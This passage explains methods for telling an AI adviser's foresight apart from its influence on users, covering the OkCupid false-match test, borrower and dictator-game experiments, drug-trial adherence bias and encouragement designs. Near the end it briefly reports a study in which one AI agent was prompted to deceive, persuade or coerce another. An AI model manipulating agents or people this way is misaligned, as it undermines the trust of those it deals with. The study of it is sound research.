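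If everyone hears "you will stay", the message cannot explain why some users stay more often than others. So if the users whom the adviser expected to stay do so more often than the rest, the adviser knew something about them. The message gap compares users about whom the adviser reached the same conclusion but who heard different messages. Among those expected to stay, a coin toss decides who hears "stay" and who hears "leave", so the two groups are comparable and a difference in their outcomes comes from the message. Only the message is chosen at random, because the adviser's conclusions must depend on the users for there to be any foresight to measure.

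Take the career assistants A and B again, with their shared public record of 80% and their foresight rates of 78% and 62%. Suppose each concludes "stay" for half of its users. These invented rates of staying fit those records:

| | A tells user "stay" | A tells user "leave" | B tells user "stay" | B tells user "leave" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concluded "stay" | 85% | 81% | 85% | 49% |
| Concluded "leave" | 29% | 25% | 61% | 25% |

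In ordinary use, each assistant tells users what it has concluded, so its log contains only the cells where message and conclusion agree. Those cells are 85% and 25% for both assistants. The assistants differ only in the cells where message and conclusion disagree. A has a foresight gap of 56 points and a message gap of 4, while B's gaps are 24 and 36.

The two gaps add up to the public record. For B, the truthful cells differ by 85 − 25 = 60 points, which is 24 + 36. With half of the users getting each forecast, the match rate is 50% plus half of that difference. B's 80% is therefore the 50% that a blind guess would score, plus 12 points of foresight and 18 of influence. (Real gaps may vary from row to row. The sum still works if one takes the foresight gap among users who hear "stay" and the message gap among users whom the adviser expected to leave.)

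Here the message gap is twice the influence effect because it compares two opposed messages with each other rather than with no message. That makes small effects easier to detect. Detecting A's 4-point gap takes about 2,400 users per message, while a comparison with sealed advice takes about 6,500 per group. But the four rates don't show which message changes what people do. "You will stay" may reassure people, or "you will leave" may unsettle them, and only a third group that receives no message can show which.

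### OkCupid's false match percentages

The dating site OkCupid ran an experiment of this kind. The site calculates a match percentage for any two users from their answers to questions. Rudder (2014), a co-founder of the company, explains in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that the percentage predicted which users would get on, but the company wondered whether this was only because users believed it. OkCupid therefore told some pairs with a 30% match that they were a 90% match, and some 90% pairs that they were a 30% match. It then measured whether a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages.

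| | Site displays 30% | Site displays 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual match 30% | about 10% | 17% |
| Actual match 90% | 16% | highest of the four |

The figures for bad matches come from Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, and the 16% from Refinery29 (2014). With the display fixed at 30%, a better actual match adds 6 points, which is the foresight gap. With the actual match fixed at 30%, a higher display adds 7 points, which is the message gap. OkCupid's algorithm had some ability to predict compatibility, but displaying a high number helped start conversations about as much as being a good match did. Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". He doesn't report how many pairs took part, so the 1-point difference between 16% and 17% could easily be chance.

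The comparison is also flawed because these rates cover only pairs in which somebody sent a first message, and the displayed figure affected that too. Among bad matches, Malysz gives the chance of a first message as 14.2% when the site displayed 30% and 16.9% when it displayed 90%. People who write to someone despite a 30% match may be unusually keen, or unusually indifferent to percentages, so the two sets of conversations may not have started with comparable people. Counting every pair avoids this problem. About 1.4% of bad matches reached four messages when shown the true figure (0.142 × 0.10), compared with about 2.9% when shown the false one (0.169 × 0.17), so the false figure roughly doubled the chance of a conversation that long.

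It is less clear whether this made people like each other. One reader of Rudder's post objected that users might exchange four messages because they trusted the site, and wanted to know what they thought of each other weeks later. Rudder saw a similar but noisier pattern in exchanges of contact details, but those are also an early sign of whether people like each other.

Changes in bodily measurements are harder to explain as participants being polite than changes in what they report. In 2019 the psychologist Bradley Turnwald and colleagues tested volunteers for gene variants linked to obesity, then randomly told them they had either the high-risk or the protective version, regardless of their actual results. One experiment measured exercise capacity in 116 people, and another measured how full 107 people felt after a meal. What people were told changed how long they could run and how their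 bodies responded to exercise and food. On some measures, it had a larger effect than the gene variant they carried.

### Choosing predictions by coin toss

An experimenter can test for influence without having an adviser at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl set out such a test in *Actions Have Consequences*, for outcomes that are either yes or no:

1. Toss a fair coin for each person to choose a prediction, yes or no.
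2. Give the person that prediction and wait for the outcome.
3. Count the yes and no outcomes that follow each prediction.
4. Compare the counts with a chi-squared test or Fisher's exact test. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, conclude that the predictions affect the outcomes.

The coin flip rules out selection bias. Borrowers whom a competent bank expects to default would do so more often than those it expects to repay, even if no one saw the forecasts.

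For the number of people needed in each group, the formula is:

N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] ÷ [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Here α₀ is the rate of yes outcomes after the prediction "no", α₁ is the rate after "yes", and χ² is the threshold for significance, 3.841. If the rates are 50% and 60%, N is 3.841 × 0.99 ÷ 0.02, or about 190 people per group. An experimenter should use more than that, because the formula gives the size at which a typical experiment just reaches the threshold, and about half of experiments that size would miss the effect. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 385 people per group, by the calculation used earlier for sealed advice.

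When the two rates are nearly equal, detecting the difference takes an impractically large sample. In Gower-Winter and Krempl's simulations, even 10,000 people per group were not enough to detect the smallest differences. They call cases where the available sample is too small "regions of indistinguishability", and suggest that deploying a model in such a case may be inappropriate if further tests would be costly or unethical and no other method can detect the effect.

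Some of the simulations assume that a prediction affects the outcome only when it is wrong, as when a bank refuses to lend to a sound firm and the refusal ruins it. An accurate forecaster rarely makes such mistakes, so its ordinary record would show little sign of this influence. Predictions made by coin toss are wrong half the time, so they reveal it quickly. But because they are wrong more often, the coin-toss test would overstate how much influence the accurate forecaster has in practice.

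Gower-Winter and Krempl ran a test on real data from the Open Bandit Dataset, which comes from the fashion shopping site ZOZOTOWN. For some visitors, the site had placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl dropped the centre position and treated left and right as the two predictions and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). They then drew 1,000 random samples of various sizes from the men's data. The test found the effect in 9% of samples with N = 10,000 and in 52% with N = 100,000.

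These results are more informative about sample sizes than about predictions, because the shoppers were shown items in different positions on a page and were never told a forecast. The effect was tiny, with a correlation of 0.004, and clicks were rare. The 52% figure is valid only if the effect in the men's section is real, and the only evidence for that is a single p-value of 0.014. When Gower-Winter and Krempl discarded most of the non-clicks to balance the data, detection with N = 1,000 rose from 5% to 23%, but an experimenter can do this only after seeing who clicked.

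A coin-toss test on its own measures only influence. If it used the forecasts of A and B, 57% of A's users would stay after hearing "stay" and 53% after hearing "leave". For B, the figures would be 73% and 37%. B's messages have more effect, but the figures don't show whether either assistant can tell which users are likely to stay. An adviser that chose its conclusions at random could produce the same numbers. To measure foresight too, the adviser can simply record its own conclusion before each toss, so that the same users fill all four cells of the table.

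### Telling borrowers whether they will repay

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, varied what people were told without lying to anyone. Their 566 participants played the borrower in an investment game. An investor has 10 units of money and can keep them or give them to the borrower. If the investor gives them, they triple to 30, and the borrower decides how much to return. A machine-learning model used the borrowers' answers to a questionnaire to predict whether each would repay more than 10 units, and it was right 63% of the time on test data.

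Before learning what the model had predicted about her, each borrower stated how much she would repay if it had predicted "more than 10" and how much if it had predicted "10 or less". Her answer for the actual prediction then determined the payments, so she had a reason to answer both questions seriously. The experimenters also learned how she would respond to a prediction that the model never made.

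Borrowers who were told nothing about a prediction repaid 12.15 units on average. Those told that the investor had seen a favourable prediction repaid 13.45, and those told that the investor had invested despite an unfavourable one repaid 9.13. Disclosure made the model's predictions 19.4% more accurate than in the group told nothing, although the model received no new information about the borrowers.

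Bauer and Gill also divided borrowers by how strongly they had said, in a survey, that they return favours. They call the two types reciprocal and non-reciprocal. Crossing type with message gives these average repayments:

| Type of borrower | No prediction | Hears "more than 10" | Hears "10 or less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 13.73 | about 14.1 | 9.49 |
| Non-reciprocal | 9.41 | 12.46 | about 8.8 |

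(The two approximate figures are the averages in the first column plus Bauer and Gill's regression estimates.) Predictions had a large effect when they contradicted the borrower's type, but made no significant difference when they fitted it. Without a prediction, reciprocal borrowers repaid 4.3 units more than the others. When both types heard the same prediction, the difference shrank to less than 2 units.

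This table differs slightly from the one for A and B because its rows come from a survey question, not from the model's own conclusions. The differences between rows therefore reflect the information about borrowers in the survey and don't measure the model's foresight. Borrowers also answered for both predictions side by side, which may have prompted them to give different answers, while a borrower who heard only one prediction might have ignored it. The sums were also small, at 10 cents a unit.

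Part of the effect came from what borrowers thought the investor knew. In another group, borrowers heard the prediction but were told that the investor had not seen it. After an unfavourable prediction, they repaid 10.45 units. Hearing the prediction therefore accounts for 1.7 units of the fall from 12.15, and knowing that the investor had seen it accounts for another 1.3. Borrowers appear to have reasoned that an investor who goes ahead despite a bad forecast doesn't expect much back. On average, they guessed that such an investor expected 5.79 units, compared with 12.56 when there was no prediction.

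The source of the forecast also mattered. When borrowers believed that the unfavourable prediction came from human experts and that the investor had seen it, they repaid 12.03 units, almost as much as with no prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers thought investors trusted experts more than algorithms, so investing against expert advice looked like real kindness that deserved repayment. In fact, investors expected both sources to be about equally accurate. An influence effect measured for one adviser may therefore not hold for another that sends the same words.

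### Telling people how generous they will be

Forecasts can also push people's decisions in a direction that a match rate doesn't show. *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) reports an experiment in which 754 people played the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. An AI tool trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used each player's age, income and other personal details to predict whether they would give away up to 25% of the money, between 25% and 50%, or more. The tool made a prediction for everyone but showed it only to some.

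Players who saw no prediction gave away 35.83% of the money on average, while players who saw one directly from the tool gave 31.46%, more than a tenth less. The predictions did not make players significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range, or make them miss it by significantly more. A player whose forecast was "between 25% and 50%" could give 31% instead of 36% and still count as a match, so scoring only matches and misses would not have shown the drop in giving.

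The tool changed people's behaviour even though it was less accurate than always guessing the middle of the three ranges. It was right 61.71% of the time, while about 70% of the decisions in the data fell in the middle range. Gorny and colleagues told players that the tool was 85.1% more accurate than a random guess, which would be right a third of the time.

Another group learned that a human expert had tested the tool and decided whether the players should see its prediction. Some of them read that the expert had not found the tool helpful and that they would not see a prediction. They gave about 29%, less than players who read only that they would not see one. The two groups differed only in the explanation they received, which shows why users whose advice is sealed need a neutral reply.

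The experimenters had expected reactance, which is pushing back against a perceived threat to one's freedom. A person who is told what she is about to do may do something else to prove that she can. Among players who scored above the median on a questionnaire about this tendency, those who saw a prediction gave amounts nearly 4 percentage points further below their predicted range than those who saw none. Other players showed no significant effect. Reactance fits this pattern, but so does self-interest, because these players could also have defied the prediction by giving more, and giving less left them with more money.

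Gorny and colleagues also found that, among players whose forecast came true, those who saw it directly gave about 5 points less than those who didn't. This comparison is hard to interpret because seeing a forecast may affect whether it comes true, which would make the two groups no longer comparable.

### Rankings and ratings

Some messages reach many people, and each person's response becomes part of what the next person sees. In 2008 the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts reported on an online music market where 12,207 people listened to and downloaded songs by unknown bands. At one point they inverted the popularity ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. An experimenter who stopped early would have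 seen more influence and less evidence of quality than one who waited.

Recommender systems raise a different problem because their predictions are usually checked against the users' own ratings. Dan Cosley and colleagues showed in 2003 that when people rated films again, they moved their ratings towards the prediction the system displayed, even if the experimenters had altered it. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues later found that displayed predictions also biased the ratings people gave afterwards. A system that displayed its prediction just before asking for a rating would therefore look more accurate than it was. Bauer and Gill point out that such biased ratings can also distort the data the system learns from.

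### Fixing the action and varying the message

Recommendations need another version of the design. Suppose B tells a user to take a certificate course, she takes it, and she keeps her job. The course may have taught her something useful, but she may also have worked harder because B told her it would save her job. To separate these effects, the experimenter has to keep the action the same and change what people believe about it.

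Medical researchers do this with open and hidden administration of drugs. In the open condition a nurse announces the injection and gives it in full view, and in the hidden condition a pump delivers it without the patient knowing when. Every patient gets the same dose, so a difference in relief comes from knowing that the drug is being given. For the career assistant, an employer could send all of B's users on the course and tell only a random half that B had picked it for them.

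The balanced placebo design goes further by also varying the action. Psychologists have used it to study alcohol, giving people either an alcoholic or a soft drink and telling them, independently, that it is one or the other. Applied to B's recommendation, half of the users would take the real course and half a filler course of the same length. Within each half, some would hear that B had chosen the course for them and the others that it was routine training. With these invented shares of users who keep their jobs, the arithmetic is the same as before:

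| | Hears that B chose it | Hears that it is routine |
|---|---|---|
| Real course | 74% | 66% |
| Filler course | 64% | 58% |

The real course adds 8 points for users who think it is routine, and B's endorsement adds another 8 for users who take the real course. If B's developer compared only users who took the real course on B's advice with users who took the filler as routine, the difference would be 16 points, and the developer might credit all of it to the course. But the endorsement adds 6 points even for users who take the filler. Users would gain those 6 points from almost any course B recommended, as long as they believed the recommendation.

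### False and unbelievable messages

All of these designs except Bauer and Gill's can require telling people something the experimenter knows to be false or has no reason to believe. *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea* (Dalton, 2014) notes that many of OkCupid's users felt like lab rats, while the company remained unapologetic. A reader who had run psychology experiments told Rudder that showing or hiding something is an ordinary test, but giving people a false number is lying, and recommended an independent review of such plans. OkCupid told users their true percentages afterwards, which corrects a false belief but can't restore a conversation that two well-matched people never started because the site had told them they were a bad match.

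For advice about jobs or health, the harm could be much worse. An employee who falsely hears that she will soon be gone might resign before anyone can correct the message. There are a few ways to reduce the deception:

- Ask users in advance what they would do after each possible forecast, then give them the true one, as Bauer and Gill did. This works for decisions people can state on the spot, but few employees could say how six months of working under a gloomy forecast would go.
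- Use only cases where the adviser is almost evenly divided, so that either forecast is close to what it believes. The result then applies only to close cases.
- Take two advisers that disagree about a user and toss a coin to decide whose forecast she hears. Each forecast is then one that some adviser really holds, although the user should still know that the experiment is taking place.

False messages can also fail because people don't believe them. An employee who was promoted yesterday will dismiss a forecast that she is about to leave. OkCupid's users could read each other's profiles, so a couple with nothing in common had some reason to doubt a 90% match. In a balanced placebo experiment, an experienced drinker may well taste whether the drink contains alcohol. This problem is worst in the cells that distinguish A from B, because an adviser with real foresight has good reasons for its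 conclusions, and the user often knows them too. If users ignore forecasts that contradict those reasons, the message gap will be smaller than it would be for forecasts they find believable. Users may also start to distrust the adviser, and the experiment would then measure the influence of a distrusted adviser. Experimenters can ask users afterwards whether they believed the message, but should not drop those who didn't from the analysis.

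Bauer and Gill's results suggest the opposite. Borrowers responded most to the predictions that fitted them least, perhaps because people have little to change when a prediction matches what they would have done anyway. If that holds elsewhere, an experiment that sends many wrong messages will exaggerate the influence that a mostly accurate adviser has in ordinary use. If the adviser recorded its conclusions, the experimenter can check for this by calculating the message gap separately for each conclusion, and for confident and hesitant conclusions, instead of relying on one average.

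### Effects that cancel

Like the influence effect, the message gap is an average, so opposite responses can cancel out. Suppose that hearing "stay" instead of "leave" makes 60% of users 10 percentage points more likely to stay and makes the other 40%, who resent the forecast, 10 points less likely. The average gap is 6 − 4 = 2 points. If the starting rate is 50%, detecting that gap would take about 9,800 users per message, compared with 385 if everyone responded like the majority. If users were evenly split, the gap would be zero, and measuring it would not reveal the influence however many users were included.

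Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test assumes predictions affect everyone in roughly the same way. If that assumption is false, a positive result still shows that predictions affect outcomes, but a negative result does not rule out an effect.

People sometimes go against predictions about them. Gorny and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which Hannah and colleagues gave people a personality test and then asked them to choose between pairs of card designs. The experimenters falsely told them that the test had predicted their choices with low, medium or high accuracy. People told that the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those told it was low. Because greater credibility provoked more defiance, an adviser that gains its users' trust could gain influence over some of them and lose it over others, with little change in the average.

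As with sealed advice, results for subgroups can show some of what the average hides, provided the experimenter sorts users by something measured before they hear the message. Gorny and colleagues sorted players by their answers to a questionnaire on reactance, but the players filled it in after the game, when the forecast might already have affected their answers. Bauer and Gill asked each person about both messages, which shows directly who would move towards a forecast and who would move away from it. An experimenter can also give each user many forecasts over time, choosing the message at random each time, and estimate a separate message gap for each person. This suits small, repeated decisions such as what to watch or when to exercise, where one forecast has little effect on the response to the next. It would not work for leaving a job, which most people do too rarely for an experimenter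 to learn how any one of them responds.

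## Comparing people who followed the advice with people who did not

A developer who has run no experiment still has a log of which users followed the advice and what happened to them. The obvious way to use it is to compare users who followed the advice with those who did not. This comparison doesn't require withholding advice from anyone or giving anyone a false forecast, and the result is easy to advertise: "85% of users who took our advice kept their jobs."

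Suppose a career assistant has 1,000 users. Whatever anyone tells them, the 600 who are organised each have an 85% chance of still having their jobs in six months, and the other 400 have a 55% chance. The assistant advises all of them to write a weekly work plan and says that they will still have their jobs in six months if they do. Only the organised users write the plan. They keep their jobs at a rate 30 percentage points higher than the others, but the advice has no effect, because about 730 of the 1,000 users would keep their jobs with or without the assistant.

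In general:

Gap between followers and non-followers = effect of following on the followers + selection bias

The effect of following the advice is the followers' success rate minus the rate they would have had if they had not followed it. Selection bias is the rate they would have had without following it minus the non-followers' rate. In the example, followers would have succeeded 85% of the time either way, so the effect is 85 − 85 = 0 points and the selection bias is 85 − 55 = 30 points. The log contains the 85% and the 55%, but not the rate followers would have had otherwise, so we cannot tell from it how much of the 30-point gap is effect and how much is selection bias.

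More data would not help. With 1,000 users, the gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it easily passes a test of statistical significance. A million users would shrink the margin to about 0.2 points, but the developer would still be measuring how much organised people differ from others.

The comparison also makes the assistant look more accurate than it is. If everyone had written a plan, 73% would have kept their jobs, so the assistant's promise is true of 73% of users. Counting only the users who followed the advice raises that to 85%, even though the assistant's foresight and influence have not improved.

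Selection can also hide a real benefit. Employees who have just had a warning from their manager may be the most eager to take a course. If 45% of them would keep their jobs without it and 55% do with it, the course adds 10 percentage points. But if 65% of the more secure employees who skip the course keep their jobs, the rate for those who took it is still 10 points lower.

### The Coronary Drug Project

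Medicine provides the best-known example. The Coronary Drug Project tested several drugs in men who had survived a heart attack, including clofibrate, which lowers fats in the blood. In 1980 its researchers compared patients who took at least 80% of their pills with patients who took fewer. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the shares who died within five years:

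| | Took at least 80% of pills | Took fewer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 9.6 points |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 13.1 points |

The gap in death rates between reliable and unreliable patients was even larger among men taking a placebo, so the gap in the clofibrate group does not show that taking the drug properly prevents two deaths in five. Reliable patients had almost the same death rate on either pill. Overall, 18.2% of the clofibrate group and 19.4% of the placebo group died, a difference that could easily be chance. Clofibrate also did not make patients noticeably less reliable. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) reports that 33.5% of patients on clofibrate and 32.7% on placebo fell short of the 80% mark.

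All of these men had already shown that they could take pills regularly, because the trial admitted only men who had taken at least 80% of their placebo pills during a two-month test period (Murray and Hernán, 2018, *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*). A developer therefore can't assume that screening out an app's casual users removes selection.

A later trial of aspirin found the same pattern. Among patients on placebo, 5.1% of those who reliably took their pills died, compared with 22.0% of the rest. Among patients on aspirin, the figures were 6.1% and 21.9%. Patients who take their pills may look after themselves better in other ways, and patients who are getting sicker may stop taking them. Some of these differences appear in medical records. *Adherence to cardioprotective medications and mortality among patients with diabetes* compares 2,968 patients who took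 their heart medicines regularly with 728 who didn't. Heart failure was less common among the regular takers (34.4% against 41.6%), and so were kidney problems (14.1% against 19.0%).

Medical researchers still publish comparisons of this kind. *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects* (Cole, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) lists recent trials that dropped participants who had departed from the treatment plan and did not correct for how those participants differed from the rest. That is valid only if people depart from the plan at random.

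A developer rarely has anything like the placebo group. It could create one by recommending a filler course to some users, then compare those who finish it with those who don't. Part of any gap in their outcomes might come from believing in the recommendation. Murray and Hernán similarly point out that placebos are unlikely to affect whether someone dies but may well affect how much pain they report.

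### When following and matching are the same event

If the advice predicts the user's own action, comparing followers with non-followers cannot show whether its accuracy reflects foresight or influence. Suppose an assistant tells a user "You will leave your job by June" and she counts as a follower if she leaves. Leaving also makes the forecast match, so followers match 100% of the time and non-followers 0% of the time, whether the assistant persuaded them, knew them well or guessed. Assistants A and B forecast whether users will stay or leave, so uptake for each would be the same as its match rate, 80%.

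A partial overlap can be harder to spot. Suppose the advice is to take a three-month course that is open only to current employees and has no effect on whether they keep their jobs. Of 1,000 users, 100 lose their jobs in the first three months and 100 in the next three. Half of the 900 who are still employed at three months have finished the course, and they are otherwise no different from the other half. At six months, 400 of the 450 followers (89%) still have their jobs, compared with 400 of the 550 non-followers (73%). The 16-point gap arises because the 100 people who lost their jobs early had no time to finish the course and so counted as non-followers. The developer can remove the gap by sorting only the 900 users still employed at three months and counting job losses after that point, which gives 89% for both groups.

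The same problem arises if the developer asks users at the end whether they followed the advice. Someone who kept her job may remember following it, while someone who lost hers may decide she never really did.

### Adjusting for measured differences

The usual remedy for selection bias is to compare followers with non-followers who have similar traits, such as age, health and past behaviour. This removes the bias only if the analyst measures every trait that affects both the outcome and whether people follow the advice. Each combination of traits must also include both followers and non-followers.

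In the weekly plan example, adjusting for how organised users are fails however well the assistant measures it. Suppose a questionnaire classifies 80% of each type correctly. The users it labels organised include 480 organised people, who all follow the plan, and 80 disorganised people, who don't. The followers succeed 85% of the time and the others 55%, so the gap is still 30 points, as it is among users labelled disorganised. A perfect questionnaire would leave no one to compare the organised followers with, because every organised user follows the plan. Adjustment can work only if some organised people skip the plan for reasons unrelated to their jobs.

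The researchers on the Coronary Drug Project adjusted for 40 traits measured at the start, and the gap in the placebo group hardly changed. Murray and Hernán disagree with the many people who took this as proof that such adjustment is hopeless. In a 2016 reanalysis, they used newer statistical methods and added information from the patients' later visits, since a man whose health worsens may both stop taking his pills and die. The gap fell from 10.9 points to 2.5 (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0). In 2018 they also accounted for when each man died, and their estimates ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 points.

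This shows that adjustment can remove most of a selection bias when the data are good enough. It is weaker evidence that an analyst could rely on adjustment. The 2018 analysis had wide intervals, including one from −12.2 to 13.2 for its main estimate of 0.01 points. Murray and Hernán also knew that the right answer was probably close to zero. An analyst who does not know the answer can't tell whether a remaining gap reflects an effect or an unmeasured trait. The trial had also examined these men every four months for five years, which few advisers could do.

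Advertising offers a harder test, because platforms run thousands of randomised trials and also hold detailed records of their users. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 trials that advertisers had run on Facebook. In each trial, a random control group could not see the ad. In the other group, whether a user saw it depended on Facebook's systems and the user's own activity, and in the median trial 77% did. Within this second group, Gordon and colleagues compared people who had seen the ad with people who hadn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. They then checked the results against those from the randomised trials.

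They tried two methods. Matching sorts users by their estimated chance of seeing the ad and compares users whose chances are similar. Double machine learning uses one model to predict who will see the ad and another to predict who will buy, then looks for a link between what the two models fail to predict. The table gives the median "lift", the percentage by which the ad appeared to increase each outcome:

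| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method estimated the typical ad's effect at about three times its true size for page views and nearly five times for purchases. An earlier study, from 2019, used 15 trials, older methods and far less data about users. The larger study shows that more data and better models were not enough to make the estimates accurate.

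Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors in the adjusted estimates more to the data than to the models. Facebook chooses each ad in a split-second auction, using information that it doesn't keep. The adjusted estimates were closer to the truth when more users had not seen the ad, and when the ad targeted new customers rather than people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

With advice, the user does most of the selecting, and she knows things about her boss, savings and marriage that no log contains, though she may mention some of them to the assistant. A transcript could therefore explain her decision better than an advertising log explains an auction. But what a chatbot says depends on who is talking to it, so comparing people by the conversations they had brings selection back in. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experimenter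 assigning a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down, while the troll trades insults with it. No study on the scale of the Facebook one has yet compared adjusted and randomised estimates for advice from AI assistants.

### Randomising the nudge

An experimenter can measure the effect of following advice without forcing anyone to follow it. In an encouragement design, everyone gets the same advice, and a randomly chosen half also get a nudge towards following it, such as a reminder, a shorter application form or a waived fee.

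Suppose that an assistant recommends a certificate course to 2,000 users and sends a random 1,000 of them an enrolment link. With the link, 50% take the course and 70% keep their jobs. Without it, 30% take the course and 66% keep their jobs. Then:

Effect on users moved by the nudge = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in uptake = 4 points ÷ 20 points = 0.20, or 20 points

The link led an extra 200 people to take the course, and an extra 40 people kept their jobs. If the link helps people keep their jobs only by getting them to take the course, those 40 must be among the 200, or 20% of them.

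These rates would produce the figures above:

| Type of user | Share | Keeps job without the course | Keeps job with the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the course either way | 30% | not observed | 90% |
| Takes it only with the link | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Never takes it | 50% | 54% | not observed |

Among users without the link, 90% of those who take the course keep their jobs, compared with about 56% of the rest. Comparing these users would put the course's effect at 34 percentage points instead of the true 20. The encouragement design avoids this error by comparing everyone in one random group with everyone in the other. Both groups contain the same mixture of types, so users whose behaviour the link doesn't change cancel out.

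The calculation relies on four assumptions, which statisticians worked out in the 1990s:

- Chance alone decides who gets the nudge.
- The nudge changes uptake.
- The nudge affects the outcome only through uptake. This is the exclusion restriction.
- Nobody does the opposite of what the nudge encourages. This is monotonicity.

Experimenters can use the data to confirm that the nudge changed uptake, but they must justify the exclusion restriction and monotonicity mostly from what they know about the nudge. As in other experiments, one user's nudge must also not affect other users.

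The result applies to the 20% of users who took the course because of the link, not to those who would take it anyway or those who never would. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* recommends reporting both the effect of an offer on everyone who receives it and the effect on those who use what is offered because of the offer. An operator deciding whether to send the link to everyone should look at the 4-point effect, while a user deciding whether to take the course would care more about the 20-point effect.

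Encouragement designs need many users. By the formula used earlier for sealed advice, detecting a difference between 66% and 70% takes about 2,130 users per group. If the experimenter could assign the course directly to the kind of people who take it because of the link, detecting the rise from 60% to 80% would take about 80 per group. Even with 2,130 per group, the estimate of 20 points would have a margin of error of about 14 points, because dividing by 0.20 multiplies any error by five.

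### Two trials of the formula

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) used the same calculation to evaluate an algorithm's advice. Swiss officials had to place each of 2,000 refugee cases (single people or families) in one of 26 cantons. A random half got a recommendation from an algorithm that predicted where they were most likely to find work. The other half got a recommendation that a computer drew at random under the same quotas. Officials could overrule either recommendation.

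Refugees in the algorithm's group spent 2.19 percentage points more of their first three years in work than the other group, which averaged 22.3%. They were also about 88 percentage points more likely to live in the canton the algorithm preferred. Dividing 2.19 by 0.88 gives an effect of about 2.5 percentage points for refugees who lived in that canton because of the trial. Officials followed 97% of recommendations, so most of the 12-point shortfall from 100 came from cases where the random draw happened to pick the algorithm's canton. To work this out, the researchers also needed the algorithm's choices for the other group, which were a kind of sealed advice.

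The exclusion restriction is unusually plausible here. Officials saw both kinds of recommendation in the same format, and neither they nor the refugees knew which was which, so an encouraging forecast could not have made refugees search harder for work. The main weakness is precision, since the 95% confidence interval (0.05 to 4.93 points) barely excludes zero.

An Indonesian trial shows that selection can arise even when nobody chooses whether to follow. Researchers randomly assigned villages to receive vitamin A for their children, but the distribution system missed 20% of the children who should have got it. Dodd and colleagues report that deaths were about 40% lower in the assigned villages, and more than 70% lower among children who received the vitamin because of the trial. Because the vitamin reached only 80% of the children, the 40% drop means that it lowered the death rate among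 them by 50% of the average rate (40% divided by 0.8). For this to be a 70% drop in their own death rate, they must have been at lower risk from the start. The figures imply that, without the vitamin, the missed children were about three times as likely to die as the reached children. Anyone who simply compared children who got the vitamin with children who didn't would have attributed much of that difference to the vitamin.

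### How advice breaks the assumptions

If researchers randomise who talks to the assistant and treat the advice as the nudge, the formula may misstate the effect of following the advice, because a conversation can change outcomes in other ways. It may reassure a user, alarm her or prompt her to call a friend, whether or not she does what the assistant recommends.

Suppose the conversation raises uptake by 20 points and the share who keep their jobs by 4 points, but 3 of those 4 points come from reassurance. Taking the course then accounts for only 1 point, so its true effect is 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5 points. The formula still gives 4 ÷ 0.20, or 20 points. Each point that doesn't come from taking the course adds 5 points to the estimate, and would add 20 if the conversation raised uptake by only 5 points. Sometimes the error is obvious because the estimate is impossible. If a conversation raised uptake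 by 10 points and the share who keep their jobs by 18, the formula would give an effect of 180 points, but a share can't change by more than 100.

Fresh and Shin list several features of an AI conversation that might affect people, including its opening message, length, number of turns and tone. To separate their effects, an experimenter would need to vary each one at random.

*Inter-Agent Influence (2026)* found signs of the problem in conversations between AI agents. The experimenters prompted one agent to deceive, persuade or coerce another, and treated the prompt as a nudge to make the attempt. But when the prompted agent made no false claim, the other agent still approved its request 18 percentage points more often than in conversations without the prompt. The difference was 7 points when there was no attempt at persuasion, and 6 when there was no attempt at coercion. The prompt seems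 to have changed the conversation in ways that the experimenters' measure of an attempt missed. This isn't proof, because the conversations without an attempt are a selected group.

A cleaner check is to run the experiment where people cannot follow the advice. If an assistant recommends the course to a random half of the staff at firms that don't offer it, nobody in either half takes it. Any difference in how many keep their jobs must then come from the conversation itself.

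Uptake can also be hard to define. *Generative AI in Action (2026)* describes a trial at Alibaba that randomly gave some customer service staff access to an AI assistant. The researchers treated access as the nudge and measured uptake as the share of chats in which a worker used the assistant. Monotonicity holds because staff without access can't use it. But a worker might reject a suggested reply and write a better one because they had read it. If the records count that as not using the assistant, measured uptake leaves out some of the assistant's influence.

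Monotonicity is less likely to hold when people resent being told what to do. Suppose a forceful nudge persuades 30% of users to take a course and puts off another 10% who would otherwise have taken it. If the course adds 10 points for the people it persuades and 20 points for those it puts off, the nudge raises the average outcome by 3 − 2 = 1 point. Dividing by the 20-percentage-point difference in uptake gives an estimated effect of 5 points, although the course would add at least 10 points for everyone whose decision changed.

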